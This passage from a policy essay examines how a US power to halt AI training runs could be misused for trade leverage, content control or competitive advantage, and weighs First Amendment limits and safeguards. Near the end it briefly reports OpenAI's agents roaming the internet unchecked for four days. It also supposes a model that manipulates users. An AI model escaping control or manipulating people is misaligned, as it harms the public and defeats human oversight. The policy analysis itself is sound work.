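Halting a training run at an American company gives US trade negotiators almost no leverage. If OpenAI stops training, the United States gives up part of its lead and France loses nothing it already has. Foreign governments care more about access to finished models. Just Security reports that after the June order, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". R Street thinks the order encourages building AI elsewhere, so the leverage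 from restricting access probably shrinks each time a government uses it.

A stop power would be more useful in trade talks if it covered everyone who trains on American chips or rents American cloud computers. Officials could then halt a French company's training run over a real danger, and the commerce secretary, who also handles tariffs, could offer to lift the order in exchange for better terms on cars. Officials set a precedent when they eased the chip controls as part of an agreement over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

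The US Constitution would give the French company little protection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI safety laws, notes that free-speech protection extends only to speakers within US jurisdiction. American customers might have a better claim, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda, but a model still in training has no customers. The main restraint would be fear of French retaliation.

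An international halt would create a bigger opening for secondary uses. In an interview with Kevin Frazier for Lawfare, one speaker argued that a handful of democracies in East Asia, Europe and North America control a "famously brittle" chip supply chain and could together set ground rules for how everyone uses computing power. Using that control may well be the most practical way to enforce a halt. But it would also let those governments decide who gets chips and on what terms, and they have ordinary trade disputes with many of the buyers.

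Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting, harmful regime as medium under their international halt and high if the United States races to build advanced AI alone. Joint control should also make trade bargaining harder, because no single negotiator could promise relief without the others' consent. It would protect a country outside the group less, since the members could agree to put pressure on it.

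### Content control

Safety tests mostly examine what a model writes, so a finding that a model is dangerous can become a finding about the opinions it expresses. Suppose a law lets officials halt a model that manipulates people, and evaluators find that an unfinished model is very good at changing users' minds about immigration. An official halts the run and the developer retrains the model to avoid a list of subjects, both on plausible safety grounds.

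Changing a model's answers is also the easiest concession for a company whose training has been halted. It may take little more than a few new instructions, and outsiders might never notice.

The nearest precedent is President Trump's July 2025 executive order on what he called "woke AI". The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains the text, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

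- Truth-seeking: the model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

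The order is a fairly mild precedent for censorship. It covers only what the government buys, and any customer may refuse a product it considers biased. The president also wrote in it that the federal government "should be hesitant" to regulate how private models work. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives agencies detailed instructions, which lapse in December 2027 unless the office's director decides otherwise. The instructions exempt national security systems and do not cover how agencies regulate private AI use.

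But the instructions give officials practice in judging a model's politics. Agencies may ask a vendor which kinds of answers its filters block and how the model scored on tests for political bias. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The Department of Energy (2026) issued contracting guidance on the two principles in May. An official who had a stop power and held a grudge against a developer could find the developer's own bias tests useful, although declaring a model dangerous because of its politics would still require a new law or a dishonest finding.

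Pressure on content can also come from the other political direction. The R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* discusses a legal complaint against Colorado's AI law. It argues that the law would make developers retrain their models to prevent the kinds of unequal effects on different groups that the state disapproves of, while permitting other kinds.

### What the First Amendment would block

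The Supreme Court has never decided whether a language model's output is speech. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects it because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. The paper also argues that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) makes a similar argument about training Claude on a constitution, a long document about the values the model should have.

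Salib (2024) takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Salib points out that an effective safety law has to limit what models may "say", so full protection would put many such laws in doubt. Mark and Scher take a middle position. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and the text that people produce with a model, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They still advise legislators to draft laws as if protection will be strong.

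If a court did treat a stop order as a limit on speech, the reason for the order would matter a great deal.

| Reason for the order | What the government would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The run uses too much computing power | A substantial relation to an important interest | Probably lawful |
| The model explains how to make a biological weapon | A narrow rule that serves a compelling interest | Hard to defend, but the government could win |
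| The model gives political answers that officials dislike | The same | Almost certainly unlawful |

For the weapons case, Mark and Scher rely on a 2010 Supreme Court decision that let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

The form of the law also matters, because courts distrust any rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a rule needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The AI Kill Switch Act looks weak on clear standards and prompt decisions. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden on the government from the start.

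An outright moratorium on development might face a stricter test, under which the government must prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court found that a magazine article on how to build a hydrogen bomb was dangerous enough to block, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. It would be much harder to present a judge with a forecast about an unfinished model than with a bomb design.

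These protections work best when an official admits to targeting a model for its politics. If the official cites a weapons risk instead, the case would move from the last row of the table to the middle one, and the developer would have to prove retaliation. Anthropic did so in California, where Judge Lin had already written that officials seemed to want "to make an example of Anthropic", as Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026) reports. Noble and McSherry also consider the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026), but the appeals court in Washington did not.

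A formal order over political content seems unlikely. Self-censorship is more likely, because a company that changes its model's answers to avoid an order gives a court nothing to review. Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The party in office would benefit from such self-censorship, at least until its opponents won an election and inherited the same power.

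### Competitive advantage

A regulator will want reports from rival developers, because few other organisations can find a dangerous flaw in a frontier model. A developer could use such a report to hurt a competitor without lying. Suppose three companies' models share a weakness. One company tests a rival's released model and sends officials an accurate report, but leaves out the results for its own model. Officials halt the rival's next training run because they assume the new model will have the same flaw, and nobody then tests the other two companies' models.

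Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the nearest precedent, though Amazon probably did not want the shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that similar cases should be treated alike, so Commerce should have sent letters to other developers too. The principle is right, but the abilities behind Fable's safeguards differed from those behind GPT-5.5's.

Officials can also favour some companies without any report from a rival, by enforcing the law against only one developer. The Constitution offers limited protection against this. Mark and Scher think that restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to raise equal-protection problems and that due-process concerns are negligible. They are discussing a general licensing system, so a company singled out from spite might have a stronger case, but it would still need its competitors' confidential information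 to prove it.

A rival could gain a lot from a halt. If a developer releases a new model every six months, a 90-day halt lets its competitors gain half a generation on it. Dario Amodei seems to have foreseen the problem. In an essay published days before the June letter, he asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes.

### Safeguards and what they cost

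Each route to misuse has a safeguard that fits it better than the others.

| Misuse | Safeguard | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Ban on payments or favours in return for relief | Almost no delay, but officials must refuse some useful offers |
| Trade leverage | Automatic expiry | A dangerous run could resume if officials miss a deadline |
| Content control | Court finding before the order | Hours or days of delay |
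| Competitive advantage through a rival's report | Independent assessor | A day or two if the assessor knows the model, much longer otherwise |
| Competitive advantage through selective enforcement | Equal treatment of comparable models | Officials may have to choose between halting several companies and halting none |

The ban on payments offers the best trade-off, because it applies only after the run has stopped. It would have to cover "voluntary" gifts as well as payments under other laws, such as the chip tariff. A strict ban would also have blocked Anthropic's June promise to give the government computing power for safety tests. Congress could make an exception for concessions that directly reduce the danger named in the order.

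Automatic expiry works well against the use of stop orders as trade leverage. Trade talks usually take months, so an order that lapses after two weeks unless an independent reviewer upholds it gives a negotiator little to offer. But the same rule could wreck an international halt, since other countries would not stop their own training runs if the American halt might end through a missed deadline. A halt under a treaty would need to continue until the parties jointly decided to end it.

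Requiring a court finding before a stop would cause the longest delay. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a delay of hours or days could be too late, and that a government might need to stop several companies at once. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days in July. Waiting for a judge would not have made that case worse, because OpenAI recognised its own role only afterwards, but a day's delay could matter a lot in a faster attack.

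Congress could require a court finding before officials stop a training run only when the evidence concerns a model's output to its users. If a model has escaped or is attacking someone, officials could act before going to court. Weapons instructions would require a court finding first, but an unfinished model that no outsider can use will rarely teach anyone to make a weapon within a day.

An assessor's review and an equal-treatment check can both take place after a stop order is issued. Officials could halt one company's training at once, then test comparable models within a month and explain any difference in treatment. Congress could also require any company that reports a flaw in a rival's model to submit its own model to the same test. This would discourage malicious reports, but probably also some honest ones.

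### Would a statute narrow the power or add to it?

Many critics of the June order want Congress to act. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes the current arrangement as a disguised licensing system in which companies that avoid "voluntary" tests can expect retaliation. Londoño also dislikes formal approval of the kind the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. But under a formal system, regulators would at least have to publish their reasons and allow appeals.

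Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which supports AI oversight, objects that the administration chose "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". R Street warns that any later administration can now use export controls against any developer in the same way. If officials already have this power, a statute could limit it.

The opposing worry is that officials would gain a new power while keeping their existing ones. That would happen under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would only partly prevent it.

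Much of this disagreement disappears if we consider released models and training separately. Officials have already taken released models offline, so a statute that replaced their improvised powers would narrow what they can do. They have not halted a training run, and they probably lack the authority. Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation before an agency can regulate AI development in this way. A statute on training would therefore give officials a new power and remove developers' best legal argument against a halt. The White House could already ask a company to pause a run and hint at export controls on the finished model, but the company would have a better chance of refusing successfully without a statute.

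Very strict limits could also backfire. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, and officials stuck with a slow procedure would be tempted to go back to secret letters. Political pressure to act is considerable. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused. The article also warns that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who would give the order, what would shut down and when that would be justified. A statute that answered those questions, worked quickly and closed off the other routes could narrow the government's power over released models, but it would still give the government a new power over training.
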